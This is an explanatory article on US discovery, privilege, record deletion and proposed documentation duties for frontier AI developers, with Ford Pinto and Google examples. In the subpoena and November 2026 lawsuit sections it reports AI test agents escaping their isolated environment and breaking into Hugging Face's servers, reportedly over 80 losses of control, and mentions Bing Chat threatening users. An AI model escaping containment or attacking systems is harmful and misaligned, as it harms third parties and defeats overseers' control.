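# Written records of AI risk inside companies, and the legal duties to document it

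## Company records and who can demand to see them

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their systems for dangers, argue about the results and then decide what to release. Most of that work leaves written records. In the United States, people who sue such a company and officials who investigate it can often force it to hand those records over. Most of the rules on what they can get are old ones that courts worked out in disputes involving drug makers, accountants and banks. A few newer laws also require AI developers to keep certain records.

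In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually identified in law by training compute and revenue) is about to release a new model. The model should refuse to help with dangerous biology, such as making a pathogen more contagious. A researcher asks it 200 questions of this kind, worded indirectly as a determined user might word them, and it answers ten. The refusals seem to fail 5 per cent of the time, but with ten failures in 200, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 9 per cent. No biologist has yet checked whether the ten answers would help anyone.

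She can email the result to the head of the release team, which leaves a dated document with names on it. She can raise it at a meeting, which leaves people's memories and whatever the note-taker writes down. Or she can tell one of the company's lawyers, in which case a court may never learn what they said.

### What a developer writes down

Some of a developer's records contain findings, such as the questions, answers and scores from the refusal test, or an incident log in which staff enter what went wrong with a model and when. Others contain risk deliberation, the internal discussion in which staff and managers weigh a danger and decide what to do about it. Chat messages, meeting notes and the memo that approves a release are mostly deliberation. One document often contains both. In an email that reads "5% failure, I think we should hold the launch", the failure rate is a finding and the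 rest is deliberation.

Developers also publish some of what they write. A safety framework is a developer's written policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. A model report, which many companies call a system card, accompanies a release and gives selected test results. In the invented case, the report could truthfully give a 95 per cent refusal rate but omit that two engineers wanted to postpone the launch.

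Companies' unpublished records matter because applying a safety framework depends heavily on judgement. Early versions of the frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind committed each company to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for what a model could do. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that a pause is extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Often the people who build a model also run its tests, and part-time directors depend on what executives tell them. Schuett wants internal auditors to attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to find out whether a company follows its framework in substance or only as a formality. A plaintiff's lawyer would want the same documents, largely to find out whether the company followed its framework.

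Prompts to AI tools are the newest kind of record. In *Algorithms as Exhibit A* (2026), which covers employment disputes, the law firm Morrison Foerster warns that people are often more candid with a chatbot than in email. Requests for chatbot logs are not yet widespread, but the firm expects more of them. If the researcher asks an AI assistant whether one failure in twenty is bad enough to delay a launch, she has made a record, even if she doesn't think of it as one.

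### Discovery and subpoenas

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party must disclose, without being asked, the witnesses and documents it may use to support its own case. The opponent has to request the documents that damage that case, and the request can cover email, chat and test data.

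Other legal systems give an opponent much less access to company records. Germany and France, for instance, have no general discovery stage. A litigant there usually has to identify the particular document it wants, which is hard if it doesn't know that an email exists.

US officials can issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, while they are still investigating and before any lawsuit. A current dispute over subpoenas concerns AI risk. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a suit against OpenAI that November, accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen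 external communications. The state wanted details of every such incident known to the company, and says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI disputes these allegations. In a statement reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company says it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The two accounts can both be true, because a company can publish a good deal about an incident of its choosing and still withhold the log that lists the others.

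### What a lawyer's involvement protects

Attorney-client privilege protects some communications with lawyers from disclosure. Judge Stein (2026) set out its three elements in *Opinion & Order*, a ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The communication must be between client and attorney, the client must have meant it to be confidential and kept it that way, and its purpose must be to get or give legal advice.

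The leading case on attorney-client privilege for companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, investigated possible bribery after accountants found in 1976 that a subsidiary had made payments to foreign officials. Its general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire and, with outside lawyers, interviewed dozens of staff. The tax authorities demanded the answers and the interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior people who could act on the legal advice, partly for fear of creating a broad "zone of silence" over company affairs. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because junior and middle-level employees often have the information the lawyer needs. Our researcher can therefore have a privileged conversation with company counsel even though she doesn't make decisions about the release.

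The same judgment limits the privilege to communications, so it does not protect the underlying facts. The tax authorities had a list of the employees who had talked to Upjohn's lawyers and were free to question them, and had already interviewed about 25. So the researcher may decline to reveal what she wrote to counsel, but if an opposing lawyer asks her under oath how often the refusals failed, she has to answer. Sending the test output to a lawyer does not make the output privileged either. Litigants sometimes read the passage about facts too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who relied on it to seek the notes of a lawyer who had investigated her complaint. The passage allows litigants to ask witnesses what they know, but does not entitle them to the lawyer's notes.

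Copying a lawyer into a conversation is not enough to keep it out of a lawsuit. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of a Slack discussion it had withheld, in which ten people discussed deleting data obtained from Library Genesis, a pirate library. She found that the vast majority of the messages contained no request for legal advice, according to *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

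Discussions that really do go through lawyers are much better protected, as a later dispute in the same copyright case showed. In 2022 OpenAI deleted two training datasets that it had made from pirated books, and it told the authors suing it that the reason was "non-use". The authors argued that by giving a reason OpenAI had waived its privilege over the discussions behind it. Wang agreed with them, but Stein overruled her in February 2026 because OpenAI had disclosed no legal advice by saying "non-use". The authors therefore know when the deletion happened and who took part, and they can ask about unprivileged facts, but they do not get the exchanges with counsel. Under the same rule, a plaintiff in the biology case might easily prove the one-in-twenty result yet never learn why the company released the model anyway.

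A company can lose the privilege if it defends itself by saying that it honestly believed its conduct was lawful, because the opponent may then see the advice behind that belief. Stein records that OpenAI avoided this by telling the court it would present no such defence. The privilege also has a crime-fraud exception. The party that invokes it must show probable cause that the particular communication furthered a crime or fraud, and that the client meant it to facilitate or conceal the wrongdoing. Wang read a sample of the documents in private and declined to apply the exception, because the alleged crime, the downloading of the books, was over before anyone discussed deleting them. Stein upheld her on that point. Under this standard, a developer keeps its privilege when it asks counsel how exposed it would be if it released the biology model, but probably not when it asks for help in lying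 to a regulator about the test.

The work-product doctrine separately protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares in anticipation of litigation. This protection is weaker in one respect, because an opponent can obtain the material by showing substantial need and no other way to get the equivalent without undue hardship. A lawyer's own impressions and theories are far harder to obtain. The doctrine doesn't cover a refusal test that the developer runs before every release, since that is ordinary business, but it may well cover a repeat of the test that counsel orders after a claimant's letter arrives. The doctrine dates from *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court feared that without it "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". The Court was concerned with lawyers' files, but an engineer might leave things out of email for the same reason.

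Courts have begun to decide whether privilege and work-product protection cover material from chatbots. Morrison Foerster describes a criminal defendant, Heppner, who used Claude on his own initiative to analyse possible charges and then gave the results to his attorney. The court held that neither protection applied. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman representing herself was able to withhold her ChatGPT material from her opponent as work product because she was in effect her own lawyer.

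### Deleting records

Companies use retention schedules to set how long they keep each kind of record before deleting it. In a 2005 case about an accounting firm, the Supreme Court accepted that such schedules are "common in business" and serve partly to keep information from outsiders, including the government, in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States*. The firm's officials knew that the securities regulator was about to investigate when they told staff to follow the retention policy, including its rules on destroying records. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* reports that the Court unanimously overturned the firm's conviction. The statute at issue applied only to defendants who were conscious of wrongdoing and had a particular official proceeding in mind. The ruling does not leave companies free to destroy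 records, because Congress had already added a broader offence in 2002.

In civil cases, a company must preserve evidence once litigation is reasonably foreseeable. It must then suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to keep material that may be relevant to an expected or current lawsuit. Judges decide case by case when the duty began, and a vague complaint is not enough to trigger it. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to preserve.

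A rule that took effect in December 2015 governs what happens when a party in federal court loses electronic records. *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), an article in the journal *Judicature*, explains the rule. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the records, they can't be restored or replaced, and the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than the harm requires. Heavier penalties, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable or deciding the whole case against the party, require a finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Gross negligence is not enough. Plantronics received a $3 million sanction because one of its executives deleted email in bad faith. The tractor maker Deere avoided a finding of bad faith because it had destroyed the documents under a routine policy.

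Suppose the researcher reports her result in a company chat that deletes messages after 60 days. The deletion is probably lawful if nobody has threatened a claim by then and no other law requires the company to keep the messages. If misuse of the model comes to light two years later, her report and many other records could already have been lawfully deleted.

### Why it matters what the company knew

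Plaintiffs want these records because liability often depends on what a company knew. A company can be negligent if it fails to take reasonable care against harms that a reasonable company would have foreseen, even if it did not foresee them itself. But an email in which its own researcher anticipates the harm makes the plaintiff's case much easier to prove. California makes a similar argument in its suit against OpenAI, though it claims public nuisance and unfair business practices rather than negligence. The attorney general argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replies, in a statement to Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face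 hack*), that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

Knowledge matters even more when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows them on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice includes "despicable conduct" done with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages*, the plaintiff must prove the despicable conduct as well as the disregard.

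When the defendant is a company, the culpable state of mind must belong to an officer, a director or a managing agent (roughly, an employee with real discretion over company policy). The researcher's knowledge alone would not be enough, but her email to a vice-president, with the reply "noted, ship it", might be. Test output can prove that the refusals failed, but proving who heard about the failure and went ahead requires a record of deliberation.

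### Four acts that are easy to confuse

People often speak of a company "hiding" its records when they mean one of four things, and the law treats each differently.

| Act | In the biology case | What an opponent can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Not writing | The researcher mentions the result at a meeting and nobody takes notes | Testimony from those present, and the test output if it survives |
| Deleting | She sends a chat message, which the system erases after 60 days | Other copies and testimony, plus court-ordered remedies if a duty to preserve had begun |
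| Shielding by privilege | She asks company counsel for legal advice about the result | The failure rate and other facts, but not the exchange with counsel |
| Keeping confidential | She writes a report that only the release team may open | The whole report, usually under a court order that limits who may read it |

Even careful reporters confuse confidentiality with privilege. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) describes Judge Wang as rejecting OpenAI's "confidentiality claims", when the question before her was privilege. The difference matters because a company can still have to produce documents it has marked confidential.

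These rules hardly apply when someone never writes a concern down. Spoliation requires that a record once existed, and a litigation hold preserves only what somebody has already written. Neither obliges a researcher to send an email about a risk. That would take a documentation duty, which is a legal requirement to create, keep or hand over specified records.

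## Why a company may prefer not to write risks down

If companies reliably wrote their safety concerns down, a documentation duty would add little. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that without such a duty companies will tend to keep dangers out of writing. Most of their paper answers people who want governments to wait for stronger evidence before regulating AI. Much of that evidence would have to come from the companies that regulation would affect, so it matters what those companies have a reason to write. The argument about records is short:

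1. In a lawsuit, an opponent can demand what a company's staff wrote about a danger.
2. A written warning can lose the company the case, because it shows that people inside knew.
3. If no law requires the warning, the company breaks no rule by leaving it out.
4. A company that wants to avoid liability will therefore discourage its staff from writing warnings.

Discovery works much as the argument assumes, except for privileged material, and spoliation law doesn't require anyone to create a record. The argument still needs evidence that written warnings raise liability and that companies respond by writing less. Casper and colleagues support these claims with a piece of legal advice and a judgment about a car. Their AI example concerns what a company told the public. Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, but its engineers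 may have written a thorough explanation for themselves.

### What lawyers advise

FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, a guide to avoiding what it calls "bad" documents, gives the example of an engineer who notices a potential liability in a design and emails a supervisor. The engineer means to help, but if someone sues, the email may prove that the company had "notice of the problem". FindLaw recommends that staff with concerns about a product telephone or meet in person, since even a video call leaves less of a trail than email. It also tells them to avoid the word "liability" and to copy as few people as possible.

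Casper and colleagues quote the passage about the engineer fairly but leave out some of the context. FindLaw objects partly because engineers misuse legal terms, which better wording would fix. Its guide also says that once a bad document exists, the company should deal with the issue it raises. A company that followed all the advice would fix the design fault but have little written record of how it learned about the fault.

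Other lawyers give similar warnings. In a seminar paper, the law firm Weil (2012) observed that claimants use internal documents to argue that a company put business considerations before safety warnings, and that this does damage even if the company can show the documents were quoted out of context. Three lawyers at the firm Maslon, in a guide for the Association of Corporate Counsel, list "risk" among the words to keep out of written communications. They point to cigarette makers, which faced nearly 800 suits from the 1950s onward and won most of them while their key documents stayed secret. In the 1980s one plaintiff's attorney obtained a small set of internal papers showing that the companies knew nicotine was addictive. Settlements eventually ran to hundreds of billions of dollars.

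This advice is addressed to companies in general. It shows that lawyers who defend companies believe written warnings cost their clients money, but not how often staff follow the advice.

### Grimshaw v. Ford

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire. Its driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with disfiguring burns. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and Gray's family about $560,000. The trial judge found the punitive award excessive and said he would order a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted $3.5 million in punitive damages instead. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), the California Court of Appeal upheld both the finding against Ford and the reduction.

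Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank, which sat behind the rear axle, could puncture and leak at 21 miles per hour. A Pinto with a reinforced rear passed a test at 20 miles per hour, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. The judgment lists individual fixes that cost about $2 to $10 a car. The test results reached the executives who approved production.

In April 1971, six months before Ford built the Grays' car, a Ford vice-president chaired a meeting about a report that became exhibit 125 at the trial. The report recommended delaying the fitting of protective "flak suits" or bladders to fuel tanks from 1974 to 1976. These cost $4 to $8 a car, and the delay would save $20.9 million across all Ford cars, including the Pinto. The court said a jury could reasonably infer that managers knew how to make the tank safe and waited to save money. Because Ford had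 lost at trial, the court was reading the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour.

The case supports the claim that written warnings raise a company's liability, but mainly for punitive damages. Gray's family won under strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. On appeal, Ford did not dispute the amount of compensation.

Avoiding written records would not have been enough to protect Ford either. The plaintiffs' main witness on management's decision was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests. He testified that the most senior managers went ahead knowing the danger. He also told the jury about conversations in which two engineers complained that management would not change the design if it cost money.

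### The Pinto memo

Many people remember the Pinto case for a different document, a cost-benefit memo. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford waited eight years to fix the car because a cost-benefit analysis, which put a dollar value on human life, showed that fixing it sooner wouldn't pay. The memo exists, and the article printed its figures. Ford valued 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of $49.5 million. Preventing them would cost $11 a vehicle on 12.5 million cars and light trucks, or about $137 million.

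However, the memo's heading refers to fuel leaks in a rollover test, but Grimshaw was hurt in a rear-end collision. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected the popular story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog critical of litigation, Schwartz showed that the memo concerned American cars in general and did not compare the cost of compensating victims with the cost of changing a design. Ford wrote it for federal regulators and used the regulators' figure for the value of a life.

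The Pinto's fire record was also less unusual than its reputation suggests. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business-ethics article that relies heavily on Schwartz, reports 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, compared with 7.3 for small cars generally. Pintos did worse in rear-end fires. In one Ford analysis, their fatality rate was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars, though Schwartz doubted that anyone could conclude much from it.

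Exhibit 125 covered the Pinto and weighed a delay in safety equipment against the money saved, so these corrections do not clear Ford. They also show that Ford wrote both the memo and exhibit 125 in response to safety standards the government was considering, and ran the crash tests partly to see whether the Pinto would meet one of them. Without the regulators, Ford might have put much less on paper.

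Schwartz also thought that many companies hesitate to weigh costs against benefits at all, because jurors find doing so unconscionable. Yet the California Supreme Court's ruling in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, issued two weeks before Grimshaw's case went to the jury, encourages manufacturers to consider these trade-offs. A written record of the analysis that the law encourages may therefore hurt a manufacturer in front of a jury.

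### How a duty to document would change the incentive

Among 15 policy goals, Casper and colleagues want governments to require developers to document their risk assessments, safeguards and incidents. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Such requirements are process regulation, which sets rules for how a developer works, such as testing and documenting, rather than limits on what it may build. Casper and colleagues hope the requirements will produce what they call the 7D effect, short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds".

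In the hypothetical biology case, the law would require the developer to record that the model answered ten of 200 dangerous questions. Its managers would know that a regulator or a plaintiff might read the file. The file would be evidence against the company if it released the model immediately, but evidence of care if biologists reviewed the ten answers, engineers retrained the model and a second test went better. Because the managers could no longer make the file look better by leaving the finding out, they would have a stronger reason to deal with the danger.

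A duty to document risks works only if someone outside the company reads the files critically. Otherwise developers could satisfy it with bland paperwork, so the paper also argues that courts should be able to compare one developer's documents with another's.

They consider two objections. The first is that documentation is a burden. They reply that it is far lighter than limits on what developers may build, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. The second is that the information will lead to stricter rules or more lawsuits. They reply that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people, and that a democratic society should not need protection from such evidence. This is a good answer for a legislator, but it will not reassure a company that stays silent because the evidence might persuade people.

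### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a developer writes a danger down only if

b + s > p × d

where *b* is the record's value to the company, both for safety work and for its defence in court, and *s* is the penalty it expects for having no record. The chance that an opponent obtains the record in discovery is *p*, and *d* is the extra amount the company then has to pay. With a 5 per cent chance of discovery and an added payout of $200 million, the record has an expected cost of $10 million. If it is worth $4 million to the company, silence pays unless the expected penalty exceeds $6 million.

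| Change to the example | p | d | b | p × d | Penalty needed to make writing pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $200m | $4m | $10m | More than $6m |
| Discovery more likely | 20% | $200m | $4m | $40m | More than $36m |
| Discovery less likely | 1% | $200m | $4m | $2m | None |
| Larger payout | 5% | $1,000m | $4m | $50m | More than $46m |
| Smaller payout | 5% | $50m | $4m | $2.5m | None |
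| More useful record | 5% | $200m | $12m | $10m | None |

Making records easier to obtain gives the company more reason to avoid creating them. If courts narrowed privilege and *p* rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the penalty needed would rise sixfold. Lawmakers who want outsiders to see more therefore also have to penalise missing records. Because *s* is an expected penalty, the fine itself must be much larger. A regulator that catches one missing record in ten would need a fine of more than $60 million for the expected penalty to exceed $6 million.

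A company can also lower *p*, the chance of disclosure, while still recording the risk. If its researcher reports the danger to company counsel while seeking legal advice, privilege might cut *p* to 1 per cent. A plaintiff could then get only the underlying facts. Because the company keeps most of the benefit of the record, writing the risk down is worthwhile even without a penalty for failing to do so.

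The 7D effect works mainly through *d*. A developer that must keep the record can still reduce the payout by responding well to the problem it describes. For example, an email about a failure costs the developer little in court if engineers fixed the failure the following week.

The payout is very hard to predict. If *d* is the original $125 million award in Grimshaw and the other figures are unchanged, staying silent is worth $2.25 million more than writing the risk down. Writing it down is clearly better if *d* is the final $3.5 million. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors in another fuel-tank case, and *Polishing up the Pinto* reports that the punitive damages were later reduced to around $1 billion. Lawyers who remember the verdicts better than the reductions will advise more silence than the final sums justify.

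The example also assumes that a company calculates exactly, but real companies do so only roughly. In a later review of research on accidents, Schwartz concluded that liability makes people and companies safer, but without the precision that economic models assume. In addition, *b* includes only what the company gains. If a warning would spare strangers $50 million of harm for which nobody would ever sue, a company that looks only at its own costs will ignore that benefit.

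### What silence costs a company

Casper and colleagues say little about how a record can help the company that keeps it, but *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. If the company is sued for negligence, a dated file of tests, fixes and retests is good evidence that it took reasonable care.

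The most direct support cited for keeping records comes from nuclear power. Work by Decker and Rauhut with judges, attorneys and insurers found that records of good governance can significantly reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make it easier to get insurance and finance. This is professional opinion about another industry, without a comparison of actual verdicts, but it is relevant because judges and insurers are the people whose reactions matter here.

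Kierans and colleagues also think a developer could be found negligent for failing to keep records. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio receiver, even though going without one was common, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risk, which involves documenting risk decisions. If courts came to treat the framework as reasonable practice, developers could be penalized for missing records without any new statute. Courts may not take that view, and a plaintiff would still have to show that the failure to document helped cause the harm.

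The two papers can be reconciled, because a record helps a company that found a danger and dealt with it but hurts one that went ahead regardless. Companies therefore have the most reason to avoid writing down the decisions that outsiders have most reason to examine. But the researcher writes her email before anyone has decided what to do, so nobody yet knows whether it will help or hurt the company. A cautious lawyer may advise her to telephone instead, even if the email would have turned out to help.

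A lack of written records can also hurt a company in court. The Maslon lawyers describe a supply dispute in which the other side had emailed its own summary of each important call and their client had rarely replied. By the time of the lawsuit, many of the client's key employees had left and the rest remembered little. The lawyers now advise companies to document meetings regularly. They also advise employees against writing that something should be kept out of writing, presumably because a jury would draw conclusions from it.

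Those conclusions could include wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding knowledge in order to deny having it. A company that knew of a failure and told staff not to mention it in email would give a plaintiff some evidence that it consciously disregarded the danger. If staff deleted an email they had a duty to keep, the company could be even worse off. ASIS International (2023), an association of security professionals, published a warning that a successful claim over deleted information may do far more harm than the information would have done.

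But a plaintiff needs a witness to prove wilful blindness, and witnesses are hard to find. Grimshaw's lawyers first met Copp in January 1977, more than four and a half years after the accident and after Ford had pushed him into early retirement. Copp said Ford retired him because he spoke out about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work. If a company's former staff all stay quiet, unwritten warnings might never come out.

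Companies also need records for engineering, which limits how much they can leave unwritten. Ford needed records of crash tests with and without a rubber bladder to learn that the bladder stopped leaks at 21 miles per hour. Similarly, an AI developer has to keep the original 200 questions and the answers to check whether retraining has fixed the model's refusals, because a large team cannot make that comparison from memory.

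Engineers need test findings more than they need a record of the debate about them. A developer can keep every test score and still decide in an unrecorded phone call whether a 5 per cent failure rate is acceptable. The pressure not to write things down is therefore strongest for deliberations about risk, the records that matter most for punitive damages.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

A recent lawsuit shows how plaintiffs use AI companies' own words. In November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with public statements by the companies or their leaders. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".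 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. A Google DeepMind paper discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs say the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems.

Such statements help show that the companies foresaw danger in general. They are much weaker evidence that anyone knew of a particular fault, in the way that Ford's managers knew about the fuel tank. The plaintiffs would probably need test results and internal discussions to prove that kind of knowledge.

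One of the quotations comes from an amended registration statement that Anthropic filed that same week for its sale of shares to the public. In it, Anthropic said that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a filing, so Anthropic had a strong reason to include the sentence even though an opponent could use it. The plaintiffs quoted it within days. The sentence also raises a doubt about the nuclear comparison in *Catastrophic Liability*, because insurers can't do much to reward careful records of a risk they are unable to cover.

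California's suit against OpenAI, filed the same month, bears more directly on internal records because the state relies on OpenAI's alleged admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. If OpenAI did give that number, it probably had some record of the episodes. A developer that had logged none of them would have had less to admit, but would also have found it harder to work out why its agents kept escaping.

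## How companies limit what is written and kept

Google is the best-documented example of a large company limiting its own records. Over two decades it taught employees which words to avoid, when to copy a lawyer into an email and when to let a chat disappear. Much of this became public after the games company Epic and the US government sued Google over competition in app stores, search and advertising. A frontier AI developer could use the same techniques to limit records of a worrying test result, though the lawsuits were not about AI risk.

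### Choosing words

In training on word choice, staff learn to avoid a list of terms that the company's lawyers think an opponent would most like to quote. Google's list included "markets", "market share" and "dominance", according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*, and the company also discouraged metaphors about war, sport, winning and losing. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* quotes government filings that date the first warnings about careless writing to 2003 or earlier. Edelman is a critic of Google but mostly quotes the court papers.

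Avoiding a word makes a document less damaging to the company if a jury sees it. Opposing lawyers are also less likely to find the document, because they usually search a company's files by keyword.

In the hypothetical biology case, such training might turn "the model is unsafe" into "refusal performance is below target". The rewording is partly good practice, because no biologist has checked the ten answers yet and "unsafe" may be wrong. But a manager who skims the second version may not realise that the model could be helping someone make a pathogen more contagious.

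Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the government's search case against Google, wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He said it was therefore no wonder that the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages of earlier ones. He still found that Google had broken the law, largely because of its exclusive agreements with other companies, which had to be in writing regardless of the training.

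### Calls and thin minutes

A discussion usually moves to a call after an employee raises a problem in writing and a colleague suggests talking instead. The next document then gives the decision without the reasons. "Let's not talk about markets and market share via email," one Google employee wrote. Another advised colleagues to discuss anything with legal ramifications, "such as privacy", in person and to write about it only after consulting the lawyers. The second message is closer to AI risk because a privacy problem can harm the company's users. Google's opponents picked these quotes out of millions of documents, so the quotes don't show how common the habit was.

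The exchange still gives an opponent a date and the names of people to question under oath, though their memories may be poor by then.

Formal meetings normally have minutes, but the note-taker can list who attended and what they decided while leaving out who objected and why. Companies have a legitimate reason to do this, since directors may argue less freely if every remark is recorded. But if directors did discuss a danger, minutes that omit the discussion make it harder for them to prove it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, partly because the board's minutes showed no regular discussion of food safety.

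Staff can also cut material from a document before it is presented at a meeting. At an August 2026 trial over social media's harms, the states suing Meta revealed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce "litigation exposure risk", as Law360's *'News To Me'* reports.

### Copying in a lawyer

Google called its training on sensitive emails "Communicate with Care". The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion to Sanction Google* (2022) reproduces a slide from the 2015 orientation for new employees, whose speaker notes offered steps "to ensure your email communication is privileged". In 2016 Google gave similar training to staff who worked on deals with phone makers to distribute its search engine. It repeated the instructions in September 2019, six days after the government's first formal demand for information. For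 any written communication about those deals, employees were to do three things:

1. Include one of the company's lawyers on the email.
2. Mark it "Attorney Client Privileged".
3. Ask the lawyer for guidance.

According to the Justice Department, Google trained employees to label emails as privileged and add a request for a lawyer's advice, without telling them to do so only when they needed legal advice. In July 2019 a product manager emailed two supervisors about a deal with the phone maker LG, recommended a position and asked what they thought. The email began with a privilege label and the words "Kate – please advise as needed", meant for a company lawyer who never replied. Google at first withheld the whole thread, including later emails between two people who were not lawyers.

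Other employees were more open about their purpose. One director asked whether someone could "put a lawyer on this thread and make it ACP", short for attorney-client privileged. A vice-president said he was adding a lawyer because his message would contain "trigger words". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, testified that he had sometimes asked for legal advice when he really wanted to keep a document confidential.

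As a lawyer told the Daily Journal, companies can apply the privilege label too broadly, and a court still has to decide whether a labelled email is privileged. But the label can still help the company, because its reviewers may take the claim at face value and opponents then have to challenge an email they can't read. Mehta found that Google's outside lawyers had initially withheld tens of thousands of records that turned out not to be privileged.

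Google called the accusations baseless. In its court filing, it said the government had misread three slides out of more than 4.5 million documents, and that the slides gave legitimate guidance on asking in-house lawyers for advice. Much of the dispute concerned "silent attorney" emails, in which a copied lawyer never replies. The law firm Proskauer reports that Google said it had initially produced about 98,000 of these emails, and that it produced another 10,000 documents after a second review.

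A lawyer who did not reply to an email may have telephoned or had nothing to add, so silence alone does not prove that the request for advice was a sham. The Justice Department counted 9,329 documents with phrases such as "please advise" close to the first name of one of five lawyers, but people who really want advice use those phrases too. The court's random sample of 210 silent-attorney emails is more informative. Google gave up its privilege claim to 26 of them, about one in eight, after it had already reviewed such emails several times. It continued to claim privilege for the other 184, but that does not establish that they were privileged.

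### Chats that delete themselves

In September 2008 Google changed the default for many employee chats to "history off". If both people in a one-to-one chat had history off, or a group chat had that setting, the system permanently erased the messages after 24 hours. The executive Kent Walker, later Google's chief legal officer, said the change would "help avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages".

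Once Google had a litigation hold in place, it told the employees concerned to turn history on for relevant conversations, so preservation depended on what each person chose to do in each chat. Some chose to have history off. In the messages Edelman collects, Pichai asks to turn a group's history off, and elsewhere a colleague warns people to be careful about "putting anything discoverable here" because history is on. One employee gave a more innocent reason, that having history off let the group "speak (more) freely". Google also wrote in an internal analysis that "[p]eople don't want chat to be discoverable."

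The government issued its first formal demand in August 2019 and sued in October 2020. Google's auto-deletion continued throughout the investigation and for more than two years after the suit was filed. Google could have overridden the setting for everyone under the legal hold, but did not do so until February 2023, seven days after the government said it would ask for sanctions. Before then, Google had told the government that its legal hold "suspends auto-deletion".

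### What the judges decided

Three judges considered the deleted chats, and only one imposed a remedy that affected the trial. In 2023, Judge James Donato found in *Epic v. Google* that Google "gave each employee carte blanche" to decide which chats to keep, according to Fox Business' *Judge accuses Google of falling 'strikingly short' in retaining employee chat messages*. Google had argued that the deleted messages were not substantive. In a statement reproduced by Legal Dive, it said any suggestion that it had failed to preserve and produce responsive documents was "simply wrong".

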